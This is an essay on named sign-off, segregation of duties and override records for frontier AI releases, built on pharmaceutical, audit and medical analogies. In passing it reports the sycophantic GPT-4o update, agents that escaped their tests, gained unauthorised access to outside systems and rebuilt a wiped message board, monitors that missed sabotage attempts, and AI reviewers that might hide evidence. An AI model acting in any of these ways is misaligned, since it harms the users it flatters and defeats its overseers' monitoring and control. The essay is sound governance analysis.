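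John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to Park about the conditions there. A later inspection found improvement but fresh evidence of rodents. Prosecutors charged Park as well as the company. Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him, the trial court fined him $250 in total, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975).

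The prosecution had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to prove that he intended the violation or took part in it. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The same rule applies to adulterated drugs, and a first offence can bring up to a year in prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although the government had accepted that it had no evidence they knew the eggs were contaminated.

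Under the Park doctrine, the court looks at who had the power to act, so a chief executive cannot escape liability by having a junior manager sign. A release record meant to support this kind of accountability should therefore identify everyone who could have stopped the release, including those who did not sign.

The doctrine would not apply to AI releases without new legislation, because it requires an existing offence. Shipping an adulterated drug is a crime, but no equivalent federal offence covers the release of a badly tested model. Prosecutors also rarely use the doctrine, so its deterrent effect on drug executives is uncertain.

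### Whether naming the signer changes behaviour

Accounting offers better evidence than medicine about the effect of signing by name, because governments and regulators set known dates from which auditors had to identify themselves. In the UK, the firm's name was enough on a company's audit report until a rule required the partner in charge of the audit to sign in their own name, for financial years starting in April 2008 or later.

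Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits before and after the signature requirement and checked the results against companies in other countries. Under the requirement, fewer companies reported profits that just reached a target, and companies' accounts contained less profit that a statistical model could not explain from the underlying business. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which warn readers about a problem in the accounts. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more work or wanted to be paid for the added risk.

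These results suggest that partners took more care, but the rule was introduced during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Comparing British companies with foreign ones only partly solves this problem, because the crisis affected countries differently.

The United States took a milder approach, requiring audit firms since January 2017 to name the partner in a form filed with the audit regulator, but not requiring the partner to sign the report personally. Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared changes in affected audits with those in several comparison groups over the same period. They found little evidence that naming partners had improved audit quality or raised fees. Allen Blay and colleagues (2014) had also found no clear improvement after the Netherlands introduced a signature requirement.

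One possible explanation is that signing a report feels more serious than being named on a form. Another is that the most important people learned nothing new from the American rule, because the partner's employer, the client's audit committee and the regulator's inspectors could already find out who was in charge. The Dutch result counts somewhat against the first explanation, since Dutch partners did sign.

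If the second is right, naming signers might have more effect in AI than in auditing, because no outside body routinely learns who approved an AI release. But an audit partner who signs a bad report can face inspectors, lawsuits and the loss of a licence, and an AI executive faces much less. The audit studies therefore suggest that naming signers in AI would have a modest effect at most.

A laboratory has no good reason to expect more honesty from moving the signature box to the top of a form. Lisa Shu and colleagues (2012) reported that people who signed an honesty statement before filling in a form cheated less than people who signed at the bottom. In 2020, the same researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data for one of the paper's three experiments, which used mileage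 figures from a car insurer's customers, and the journal retracted the paper. The experiments compared two positions for a signature, so the retraction doesn't settle whether signing itself has an effect.

### How much a signature lowers the risk

Even a conscientious signer reduces risk only by finding flaws. Suppose that 5 per cent of candidates, or 50 out of 1,000, have a serious flaw, and that a reviewer must sign before each release. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the flawed candidates stops 40, so 10 of the 960 released are flawed, or about 1 per cent. A reviewer who catches 10 per cent stops only 5, so 45 of the 995 released are flawed, or about 4.5 per cent.

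If *p* is the share of candidates with a flaw and *c* is the share of flawed candidates that the reviewer catches, the flawed share of releases is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). This assumes the reviewer never refuses a sound candidate.

| Flaws the reviewer catches | Flawed candidates released | Flawed share of releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 45 of 995 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 40 of 990 | 4.0% |
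| 50% | 25 of 975 | 2.6% |
| 80% | 10 of 960 | 1.0% |

A signature looks the same whether the reviewer catches few flawed models or many. If fear of being named raised a weak reviewer's catch rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the share of released models that are flawed would fall by only half a percentage point. If more time and full access to the test data raised the catch rate from 10 to 50 per cent, that share would fall by almost two points. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that a laboratory should put more effort into the quality of the review than into the formality of the signature.

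To do so, it would have to know roughly how good its reviewers are. It cannot learn this from past releases, because a laboratory makes too few of them and may never discover some of the flaws. Airport security services have a similar problem because real bombs are rare. They insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures and count how many the screeners notice.

An AI laboratory could test its reviewers by planting errors in practice release files, such as a result from the wrong checkpoint or the omission of a failed run. If a reviewer found 16 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. Planted errors may also be easier to find than a danger nobody has thought of, so the score is better for comparing reviewers than for predicting how many real flaws they will miss.

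### A named owner for each decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that every consequential decision about frontier AI should have an identifiable owner, meaning a person rather than a committee or job title. That person would have defined authority and could be asked afterwards why they made the decision. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have named the person responsible for its decision on GPT-6 Astra instead of writing "we".

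The laboratory would write the record before it acted. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, who overrode any warning, and whether the laboratory could still stop or reverse the decision. Someone would add what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary with the owner's name and whether anyone had objected. Only the supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

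The proposal sets conditions to keep naming an owner from becoming a formality. The owner must be sufficiently senior. The challenge must come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release going ahead, and the record must show whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored it. A serious harm would trigger a public review, which would judge the decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time. The owner could then use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not to excuse ignoring a warning without written reasons.

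Rosenbacke and colleagues would also give every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions needed for that purpose, and an expiry date. An agent can keep running long after the employee who set it up has moved to another job. For a model in internal use, a register of these details would help an investigator find the person responsible for an agent that caused harm.

The case for the proposal rests mostly on analogy. The paper collects fifty older practices, from football refereeing to flight recorders, and draws on theories of accountability, but concedes that these theories do not show that its measures would work. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper also argues that having to sign does not slow down surgeons, pilots, auditors or judges. However, the rise in British audit fees suggests that signing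 can cost money even where it helps.

### Scapegoats, defensive refusals and signers without power

A named owner could become a convenient person to blame. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, American prosecutors brought criminal charges against only one individual, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that naming someone should keep a committee from obscuring who was responsible for a decision, without making one person responsible for the failure of a whole institution. To do this, the record has to show who set the launch date, who cut the testing budget and who supplied the evidence, as well as who signed. The Park doctrine also helps because it focuses on the people who had the authority to change the outcome.

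People who fear blame may refuse things they should approve. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for individual heart surgeons and hospitals, bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients and results for the sickest patients got worse. Someone who approves model releases could similarly refuse a useful one, because nobody gets blamed for benefits the public never received.

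Refusals don't necessarily make the released models safer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate models have a serious flaw, and a frightened reviewer refuses 500 of the candidates without being able to tell which are flawed. On average, the number of seriously flawed releases would fall from 50 to 25, but they would still make up 5 per cent of the released models.

Reviewing the quality of the decision instead of its outcome should reduce this fear, though Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that some would remain. A laboratory could also require signed reasons for refusals, so that a later reviewer could tell a well-founded refusal from a merely cautious one.

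The opposite problem is a signer who cannot refuse. Someone who receives the file the night before a launch the company has already advertised has little choice, whatever authority the policy gives them. An unbroken series of approvals does not prove that the signer was unable to refuse, since the release candidates may all have been good.

Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want laboratories to publish how many decisions were challenged, how many changed as a result and how many were stopped. They consider the number of changed decisions the most informative, because a good objection often leads to a repair before anyone has to block the release. They also want laboratories to show that the power to stop a release has been used, or tested under independent observation, or to state that neither has happened.

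A laboratory could run such a test with one of its practice files. It would plant a serious flaw in it, tell the signer that the launch was due the next morning, and have an outside observer watch. If the signer found the flaw and refused to sign, the observer would check whether the deployment system blocked the candidate and whether anyone senior tried to get the refusal withdrawn.

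## Segregation of duties: separating those who build, test and approve

A signer can refuse a release more easily if they did not build the model and do not answer to the people who did. Segregation of duties means dividing work so that no one person can build, test and approve something and also alter its record. Banks use it to prevent theft, for example by having one employee enter a large payment and another release it. In medicine it also guards against bias, because people who have worked on a product for months tend to see what they expect to see and usually want it to ship.

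### What the medical rules separate

The quality unit has more power than any other reviewer in a drug company. Section 211.22 of the American drug rules (eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*) gives it authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, part-finished material and finished drugs. A production manager facing a shipping deadline therefore cannot decide that a doubtful batch is good enough.

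The unit also approves or rejects any specification or procedure that affects the drug's quality, so production staff cannot pass a failing batch by lowering the standard. The company must give the unit access to adequate laboratory facilities, because without them it would have little basis for rejecting anything.

An inspection finding published by FDAnews describes a company without this separation. The company's written procedure left out the quality unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream, a local anaesthetic, after approving its manufacturing and quality control records. The person deciding on release had therefore already accepted any errors in those records.

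Part 211 also requires a second person to check certain steps. When one worker weighs out an ingredient, another must confirm that it is the right material in the right amount, unless automatic equipment does the weighing. When an analyst finishes a test, someone else must review the original records for accuracy and completeness. These checks are meant to catch slips, such as a misread scale or a wrongly copied figure. Reviewing the test records also makes it harder for an analyst to leave out a bad result.

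For medical devices, the FDA long required every formal design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. Such a reviewer may question an assumption that the design team finds too basic to mention. In February 2026, ISO 13485 replaced the text that contained this requirement. The standard calls for reviews to include people from the functions concerned and other specialists, but it does not explicitly require an independent reviewer. Legislators who modelled AI rules on today's device rules would have to add that requirement themselves.

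People who do the work should not be system administrators, because administrators can alter its records. The draft revision of Annex 11, reproduced by Part 11 Solutions, would bar anyone involved in GMP work from having administrator privileges and limit all users to the access their jobs require. Managers would also have to review their staff's access regularly, since people change jobs and keep their old permissions. Ava's analysts, who could delete their own test data, had more access than the draft would allow. In an AI laboratory, the same restrictions would prevent researchers who trained a candidate model from editing the database that holds its test results.

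### How much a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer is useful only for catching what the first one missed. Suppose a reviewer misses 20 of every 100 serious flaws, and the laboratory adds another who is equally good. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer will miss a fifth of those 20, so 4 flaws will get past both, but if they share every blind spot, all 20 will.

Most pairs are somewhere in between. Suppose half of each reviewer's misses, or 10 flaws, have a common cause, such as a summary both people read that left those flaws out. Both reviewers miss all 10. The first reviewer misses another 10 for unrelated reasons, and the colleague has the usual one-in-five chance of missing each of them, so about 2 more get through, for a total of about 12.

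If each reviewer misses a share *p* of the flaws, and a share *s* of those misses has a common cause, the pair misses a share *p*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*) of all flaws.

| Who joins the first reviewer | Flaws missed by everyone, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 |
| An equally good reviewer with the same blind spots | 20 |
| An equally good reviewer who shares the cause of half the misses | 12 |
| A weaker reviewer who misses 40, for unrelated reasons | 8 |
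| An equally good reviewer whose misses are unrelated | 4 |

A laboratory choosing a second reviewer should therefore consider whether that person is likely to miss different flaws from the first, as well as how skilled they are. In the table, a second reviewer who misses twice as many flaws as the first, but different ones, is more useful than an equally skilled colleague who shares half the first reviewer's blind spots. Adding a third person with those same shared blind spots would only reduce the 12 missed flaws to about 10.

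Reviewers may also take less care when they know someone else will look. If two reviewers with unrelated blind spots each took so little care that they missed 45 per cent of the flaws, together they would miss about 20 per cent, as many as one careful reviewer would miss alone.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals offer the best evidence on second checks, because nurses make thousands of them and observers can count the errors. In 2016, researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses independently, so that neither nurse told the other what to expect. The policy explained the steps in detail, with a flow chart.

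Nurses carried out a second check on more than nine in ten of these doses, but only 36 checks, covering 1 per cent of the doses, were independent. In nearly all the rest, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, such as the name of the drug. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. They found 72 errors per 100 doses with a completed second check and 71 per 100 without one. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes on average.

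For lower-risk medicines, a second check was optional, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. The error rate for these medicines was lower with a check (29 per 100 doses) than without one (37). A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for. But the researchers did not assign the checks at random, so the two groups of doses may have differed in other ways.

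An auditor who counted completed checks would have concluded that the mandatory policy was working. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cautions that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. Two signatures are therefore weak evidence that two checks took place when judged by the first question of the box-ticking test.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes practice emergencies in which double-checking caught none of the 29 errors it could have caught. In 14 of those cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the mistake. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did it.

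Researchers have since tested truly independent checks in a randomised simulation published in March 2026. They gave 82 nurses from two children's hospitals sets of medicines with planted errors. Nurses checking alone found 66 per cent of the errors, and pairs found 78 per cent. If the misses had been unrelated, the pairs should have found about 89 per cent. The formula above gives roughly the observed result if about half of the misses had a common cause, though some of the shortfall may have come from nurses taking less care when they worked in pairs.

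Experience made a large difference to how much pairing helped. Experienced nurses found 63 per cent of errors alone and 83 per cent in pairs, close to the 86 per cent expected if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73 per cent alone and 67 per cent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. These junior nurses found about a quarter more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests that some were relying on their partner.

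An AI laboratory could choose two experienced reviewers and have each write down their findings before seeing anyone else's. The second reviewer should start from the model's raw answers, because the testing team's summary may leave out a problem. If the release record keeps both sets of findings with the times they were filed, an inspector can see whether one reviewer copied the other.

### Approval boards in software companies

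Software companies have their own version of the quality unit, a change advisory board that approves changes before they go live. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people who build and run software. Its *State of DevOps 2019* found that respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery performance. The report found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

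DORA's explanation is that teams waiting for approval save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to cause problems. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do. DORA still accepts that no one person should control a change from start to finish. It recommends having a teammate approve each change, recording the author and approver in software, and using automated tests to catch many faults.

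This evidence is weaker than the 2.6 figure suggests. It comes from a survey, and a company may have set up a board because its releases kept failing. DORA's performance measure also includes speed, which waiting for a board reduces almost by definition. *The New Change Management*, from the analyst firm Forrester, found that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, did not correlate with better availability or fewer failures, but that effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability. Boards may do badly partly because they spend most of their time on changes that hardly need review.

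DORA (2025) renamed its annual report the *State of AI-assisted Software Development*. *Balancing AI tensions* (Baolin and Harvey) reports that 90 per cent of technology professionals in the 2025 survey used AI at work, and that the time it saved in writing code often went into checking the result. The survey also associated greater use of AI with faster delivery and less stable software. If agents write most of a laboratory's code, it is likely to run short of careful reviewers.

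A laboratory could reasonably follow DORA's advice for the hundreds of small code changes it makes each day. A frontier release is different because it is rare, large and sometimes impossible to reverse. DORA itself would keep senior approval for decisions that trade time to market against business risk, which fairly describes most release decisions.

### Who controls the evaluators

The quality unit's authority comes from law, but an AI laboratory's evaluators have only the authority their employer gives them. They can belong to a separate team and still depend on the people whose work they judge. The head of product might set their bonuses, refuse their requests for staff, or allow them four days for a test that needs three weeks.

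A release record could cover much of this in a few lines by stating who decides the evaluators' pay and promotion, how many people the evaluators asked for and got, and how much testing time they planned and received. Testing time is the easiest to verify because it can be checked against the dates in the test log.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and decides the resources for carrying out the April 2025 framework. OpenAI also expects the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Section 211.22 places no such duty on a drug company's quality unit, which can reject a batch even when the timing is inconvenient. The group does have some control over what OpenAI examines. It approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model, and can seek opinions from independent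 experts.

Anthropic concentrates more power in one post. Its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, oversees the resources for implementing it and approves releases. Such an officer is harder to ignore than a purely advisory committee, but the same person can propose a rule, decide what it means and approve a release under it. The board provides some check, because it approves policy changes and any staff report about the officer's conduct must go to at least one board member.

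Under Anthropic's independence criteria, the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, and everyone above them in their organisation, may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic sets no comparable criteria for internal critics, and few employees could meet them, since AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. A laboratory can still avoid worsening this conflict of interest by not tying evaluators' bonuses to launch dates and by having a committee of the board set their pay.

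Reviewers can block a release only if the deployment system waits for their approval. If the launch goes ahead on schedule when they never reply, they are advisers, whatever the policy calls them. An inspector could check this in the system's settings in a few minutes.

### When the chief executive has the final word

OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on releases, and Anthropic's shares it. Both also answer to investors, watch competitors and have ultimate authority over the jobs of almost everyone who might object. An evaluator who disagrees can appeal only to the board, over the chief executive's head.

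There is a reasonable case for having the chief executive make the release decision. Someone has to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, and a specialist in biological weapons may not be the right person to do it. The chief executive sees the whole company, and outsiders will hold them responsible anyway. Giving the decision to a committee could leave nobody clearly answerable.

These arguments justify requiring the chief executive's approval, but not treating it as sufficient. A laboratory could require approval from both the chief executive and the head of evaluation, who could refuse a release but not order one. If they disagreed, the board would decide. The chief executive would still judge whether a release was worth making. A drug company's chief executive already works under a similar limit, because the company cannot lawfully ship a batch that its quality unit has rejected.

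OpenAI has part of this arrangement. Its February 2025 *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described a board committee with authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee can use that power only if it hears of a concern before launch. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, by Murati's account, the board's review depended on one executive ensuring it happened. Requiring every formal objection to go to the committee and the chief executive at the same time would remove that dependence.

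### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, although staff had doubts about it. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the staff's doubts and explains how the update passed review.

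OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test comparing a small number of users on the new version with other users, and those on the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

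OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and A/B results more weight than those people's impressions.

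The favourable results meant so little partly because users' ratings helped both to train the model and to test it. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes may have helped to make the model too agreeable. OpenAI's A/B tests also used those ratings, among other measures, and a model that pleases people too much will do well on such a test. The staff who talked to the model were less exposed to this problem because they judged its answers against OpenAI's written principles and their own experience.

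Their objection was still vague, and OpenAI wrote its account with hindsight. A company that cancelled a launch whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little. But the testers only needed the power to delay the update for a few days, so that they could try to work out what was bothering them, for example by giving both versions the same bad ideas and comparing the replies. Users already had a working version of GPT-4o, so the delay would have done them little harm.

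The account does not state who decided to launch or whether the testers had a right to appeal. OpenAI had revised its *Preparedness Framework* ten days before the rollout finished, but it covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. The Safety Advisory Group therefore probably had no formal role.

OpenAI promised afterwards to explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, and to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. These commitments give the testers' findings more weight but don't give the testers authority to block a launch, so someone else will still decide how to weigh their impressions against the scores.

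### AI models as reviewers

Laboratories can also have AI models review a release. Anthropic's August Risk Report included a critique by Claude. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. It lists this among the protections for models that can automate or greatly speed up research.

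An AI reviewer can read every transcript from a test, where a person might manage a few hundred. It has no shares in the company, but it may still not be independent of the candidate model. Models from one family usually share much of their training data and many training methods, so they are likely to share some blind spots. For example, a reviewer trained on the same kind of user ratings as the April version of GPT-4o might mark a flattering answer as a good one.

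Research on earlier models supports this concern. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that models could often recognise their own writing and tended to score it higher than other text. Switching to another company's model may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Current models may behave differently, so a laboratory would need to measure both effects in the ones it uses.

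The laboratory could measure how often two AI reviewers miss the same flaws by planting flaws in practice files. It might test human reviewers the same way, but with far fewer flaws. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 100 of 500 planted flaws. If their misses are unrelated, about 20 flaws should get past both. If 60 get past both, about half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause. The laboratory could run the same test on an AI reviewer and a person, then choose the pair whose misses overlap least.

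Planted flaws would not reveal an AI reviewer that was deliberately hiding something. Anthropic warns that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and also be good at deception and obscuring evidence. If that happens, it recommends that developers consider carefully whether AI has manipulated the key evidence. If training had given a whole family of models the same harmful tendency, adding more reviewers from that family would not help.

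When an AI reviewer comes from the same model family as the candidate, a laboratory should give much less weight to a finding of no problems than to a reported flaw. A person can confirm a reported flaw by checking the transcript, so the shared background hardly matters in that case. A finding of no problems should not replace a human review.

The laboratory also has to decide who operates the reviewing model. If the team that built the candidate chooses the model, writes its instructions and can run it again after an unwelcome answer, that team is still reviewing its own work. The evaluators should fix the reviewing model and its instructions before testing starts, and every run should go into the release log.

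### What separation costs and how to limit it

Separating duties has drawbacks. Reviews take time, and delays are especially hard on a laboratory that is already weeks behind a competitor. The people who trained a model also know it best. They remember its strange answers during training and which fixes never quite worked, and an evaluator who arrives shortly before the launch will know none of this. Builders may even become less careful once quality is officially someone else's job, as the junior nurses did when they had a partner.

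These are good reasons to include the builders in testing. Only the power to refuse a release needs to belong to people who did not build the model, and the builders can stay involved in almost everything else.

| Task | People who built the candidate | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest where it might fail | Yes, in writing | Yes |
| Set the pass criteria | Propose them | Approve or reject them |
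| Run the tests | Yes | Repeat those on which the release depends |
| Explain odd results | Yes | Record whether they accept the explanation |
| Edit or delete test records | No | No |
| Refuse the release | Yes, by withdrawing the candidate | Yes, whatever the builders think |

The evaluators could join the project during training, attend the builders' meetings and learn the model's history as it happens. After a year of this they may start to think like the builders, so the laboratory should move them between projects and have someone outside the project decide their pay and promotion. If a model later fails in a way the builders predicted in their written list of suspected weaknesses, an investigator can use the list to check whether the evaluators tested for it.

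Evaluators will sometimes refuse a release for poor reasons. A laboratory can limit the resulting delay by letting them impose a short hold, perhaps five working days, on suspicion alone. By the end of it they would have to identify a specific problem or let the release proceed. If a laboratory made twelve releases a year and the evaluators held three for the full five days without finding anything, the total delay would be fifteen working days. If the evaluators did identify a problem, their refusal would stand until the builders fixed it or the board decided otherwise.

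## Overrides, exceptions and changes after release

If a board or chief executive releases a model that the evaluators refused to approve, someone will later want to know why. Drug and device makers have established procedures for recording departures from the plan, because small things often go wrong in factories. They also have rules for changing a product after its approval. AI laboratories need both, since they usually change a model soon after releasing it.

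### How a drug maker handles a deviation

Section 211.100 of eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* requires staff to document each step as they perform it, and to record and justify any deviation from the written procedure. If the procedure allows 20 minutes for mixing a powder and a worker lets the mixer run for 26, staff must record the extra time and justify it. An explanation written that day is more credible than one written after the test results arrive, because it can't be tailored to the results.

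eCFR's *Production record review* (section 211.192) sets out the next steps. The company must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if it has already shipped the batch. A yield above the expected maximum counts as a discrepancy, as a low one does, because surplus tablets may mean that each contains too little. The company must also investigate other batches and products that could share the problem, and record its conclusions and follow-up. A batch that has not shipped stays in quarantine until the quality unit has reviewed the production records and decided whether to release it.

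The quality unit might accept the extra six minutes if it has evidence that longer mixing does not harm the powder. But if the finished product fails a specification, the company must reject the batch or, with the unit's approval, reprocess it until it conforms. ISO 13485 gives device makers more freedom. They can accept a nonconforming product "by concession" if they justify the decision, obtain approval and still meet the legal requirements, and they must record who authorised it. Such a concession is the closest medical precedent for releasing a model that has failed one of its criteria.

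Extending the investigation can uncover more incidents. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three previously unnoticed incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI investigates the root cause, scope and impact of safety incidents, but it says only that it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed" to document the lessons. A drug company must write up its conclusions from every investigation.

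### Corrective action and "retrain the operator"

After finding the cause, the company should remove it and keep it from causing problems elsewhere. The industry calls this corrective and preventive action, or CAPA, and it is a weak point. In fiscal year 2011 the FDA sent drug makers 39 warning letters, and section 211.192 was the most cited for the fourth time, according to ECA's *Production Record Review*. ECA's *Batch Record Review as GMP Deviation cited in FDA Warning Letters* traced most citations of that section to poor handling of deviations and corrective action. FDAnews' *Problems With Quality Control Unit Top 483 Observations* quotes a complaint that investigations often seem "conducted to exonerate the product". These accounts are old and concern companies that the FDA had already found at fault, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is today.

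A typical bad investigation ends with a finding of "human error" and retraining for the operator. Retraining is quick and cheap, and the signed attendance sheet lets the company close the file. Sometimes retraining is the right response, for instance when a new employee never learned the procedure. But if two ingredients come in nearly identical drums, the next operator will confuse them too, however well trained. The attendance sheet would look the same whether or not anyone had noticed that the drums looked alike, so it fails the first question of the box-ticking test.

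An AI laboratory can make the same mistake by reminding engineers of a policy, or by adding a sentence to a system prompt each time a model misbehaves. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a technical example from before the Hugging Face breach. The agents had been using an internal service to leave each other messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the message board, but this left the agents able and inclined to build another, and they did so within days of the evaluations restarting.

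A laboratory can't easily tell from later releases whether a corrective action worked. Suppose staff skip a required test in one release out of ten, and managers respond with a reminder. Even if the reminder has no effect, there is a 53 per cent chance that the next six releases will all be free of the error (0.9⁶). The laboratory would need 29 clean releases in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent, which at twelve a year would take well over two years. It is better to check whether the same mistake is still possible. If the deployment system now refuses any candidate with a missing test, an inspector can confirm this by trying to launch one.

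### What an override entry should contain

An override is a decision to proceed despite a failed criterion or a reviewer's objection. Its entry can fit on one page. In the invented example below, a laboratory wants to release a coding agent even though its monitors missed too many sabotage attempts in testing.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed criterion | The monitors had to catch at least 95 per cent of 400 sabotage attempts. They caught 364, or 91 per cent. |
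| Objection | A reviewer wrote on 12 March that the monitors lose track of long tasks, and that customers will want long tasks. |
| Written answer | Of the 36 misses, 27 came from the 100 attempts in tasks longer than two hours. In shorter tasks the monitors caught 291 of 300, or 97 per cent. |
| Who overrode it | The chief executive, signing by name on 15 March, before the launch. |
| Conditions | The deployment system stops every task after two hours. |
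| Expiry | 14 April. The agent is then withdrawn unless the chief executive and the head of evaluation both renew the override. |
| Later check | By 5 April the evaluators test the monitors on 300 new attempts in shorter tasks. Below 95 per cent, the override ends at once. |

The answer in this example is reasonable, but it relies on a subset of the results that someone looked for after the whole set had failed. With enough ways to divide the data, it is usually possible to find a subset that passes. The later check therefore needs new attempts, because running the old ones again would only confirm what the laboratory already knew.

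Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that somebody may log a real challenge only after the decision, so that the critic appears to have been heard when the criticism came too late to change anything. Timestamps on the objection, the answer and the approval would expose this, and depositing a hash with an outsider would make them hard to fake.

The expiry date keeps an exception from becoming the norm. After engineers found serious damage to the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets in 1985, NASA imposed a constraint on further launches. The manager of the booster project then waived it for six launches in a row, with each waiver covering one flight. On the next launch, in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission on the accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known about the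 constraint or the waivers.

A laboratory could guard against this by requiring more senior approval for each renewal. A second renewal might go to the board with all earlier entries attached, so the board would see the whole series and how often the promised checks had taken place.

### Why overrides may be the most informative entries

A release record showing 200 passes in 200 tests could mean that the model is excellent or that the laboratory set easy criteria. An investigator can learn more from a record with 198 passes and two overrides, because the overrides show what the decision-makers knew was wrong, who accepted it and why.

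An override entry does well on the box-ticking test. It cannot exist unless a check found something or a person objected, and it contains a prediction that its author can later be criticised for. The chief executive in the example predicted that the two-hour limit would keep the monitors effective, and by 5 April the evaluators would know if that was wrong.

If a laboratory overrode 20 objections over several years and 8 of the predicted problems then occurred, its board would have good reason to doubt the executive's judgement, or at least to ask for more evidence next time. The count would be rough, because some harms never come to light and a well-chosen condition may prevent the harm that the objector predicted, making a useful objection look mistaken.

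A record with no overrides is harder to interpret. Every candidate may have been good, or staff may have quietly changed a criterion or persuaded a reviewer to drop an objection. The laboratory should therefore also log withdrawn objections, with the reviewer's own reason for each withdrawal.

### Whether people would stop writing objections down

A formal record of dissent could discourage people from dissenting. A reviewer may not want to be known as the person who tried to stop the company's biggest launch, and an executive may prefer a phone call to a document that a court could later obtain. Some objections that people now put in emails and chat messages might then not be written down at all.

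The testing software records failed criteria, so nobody has to risk speaking up about them. If the monitors' catch rate is 91 per cent and the required minimum is 95, the launch needs an override even if no reviewer objects.

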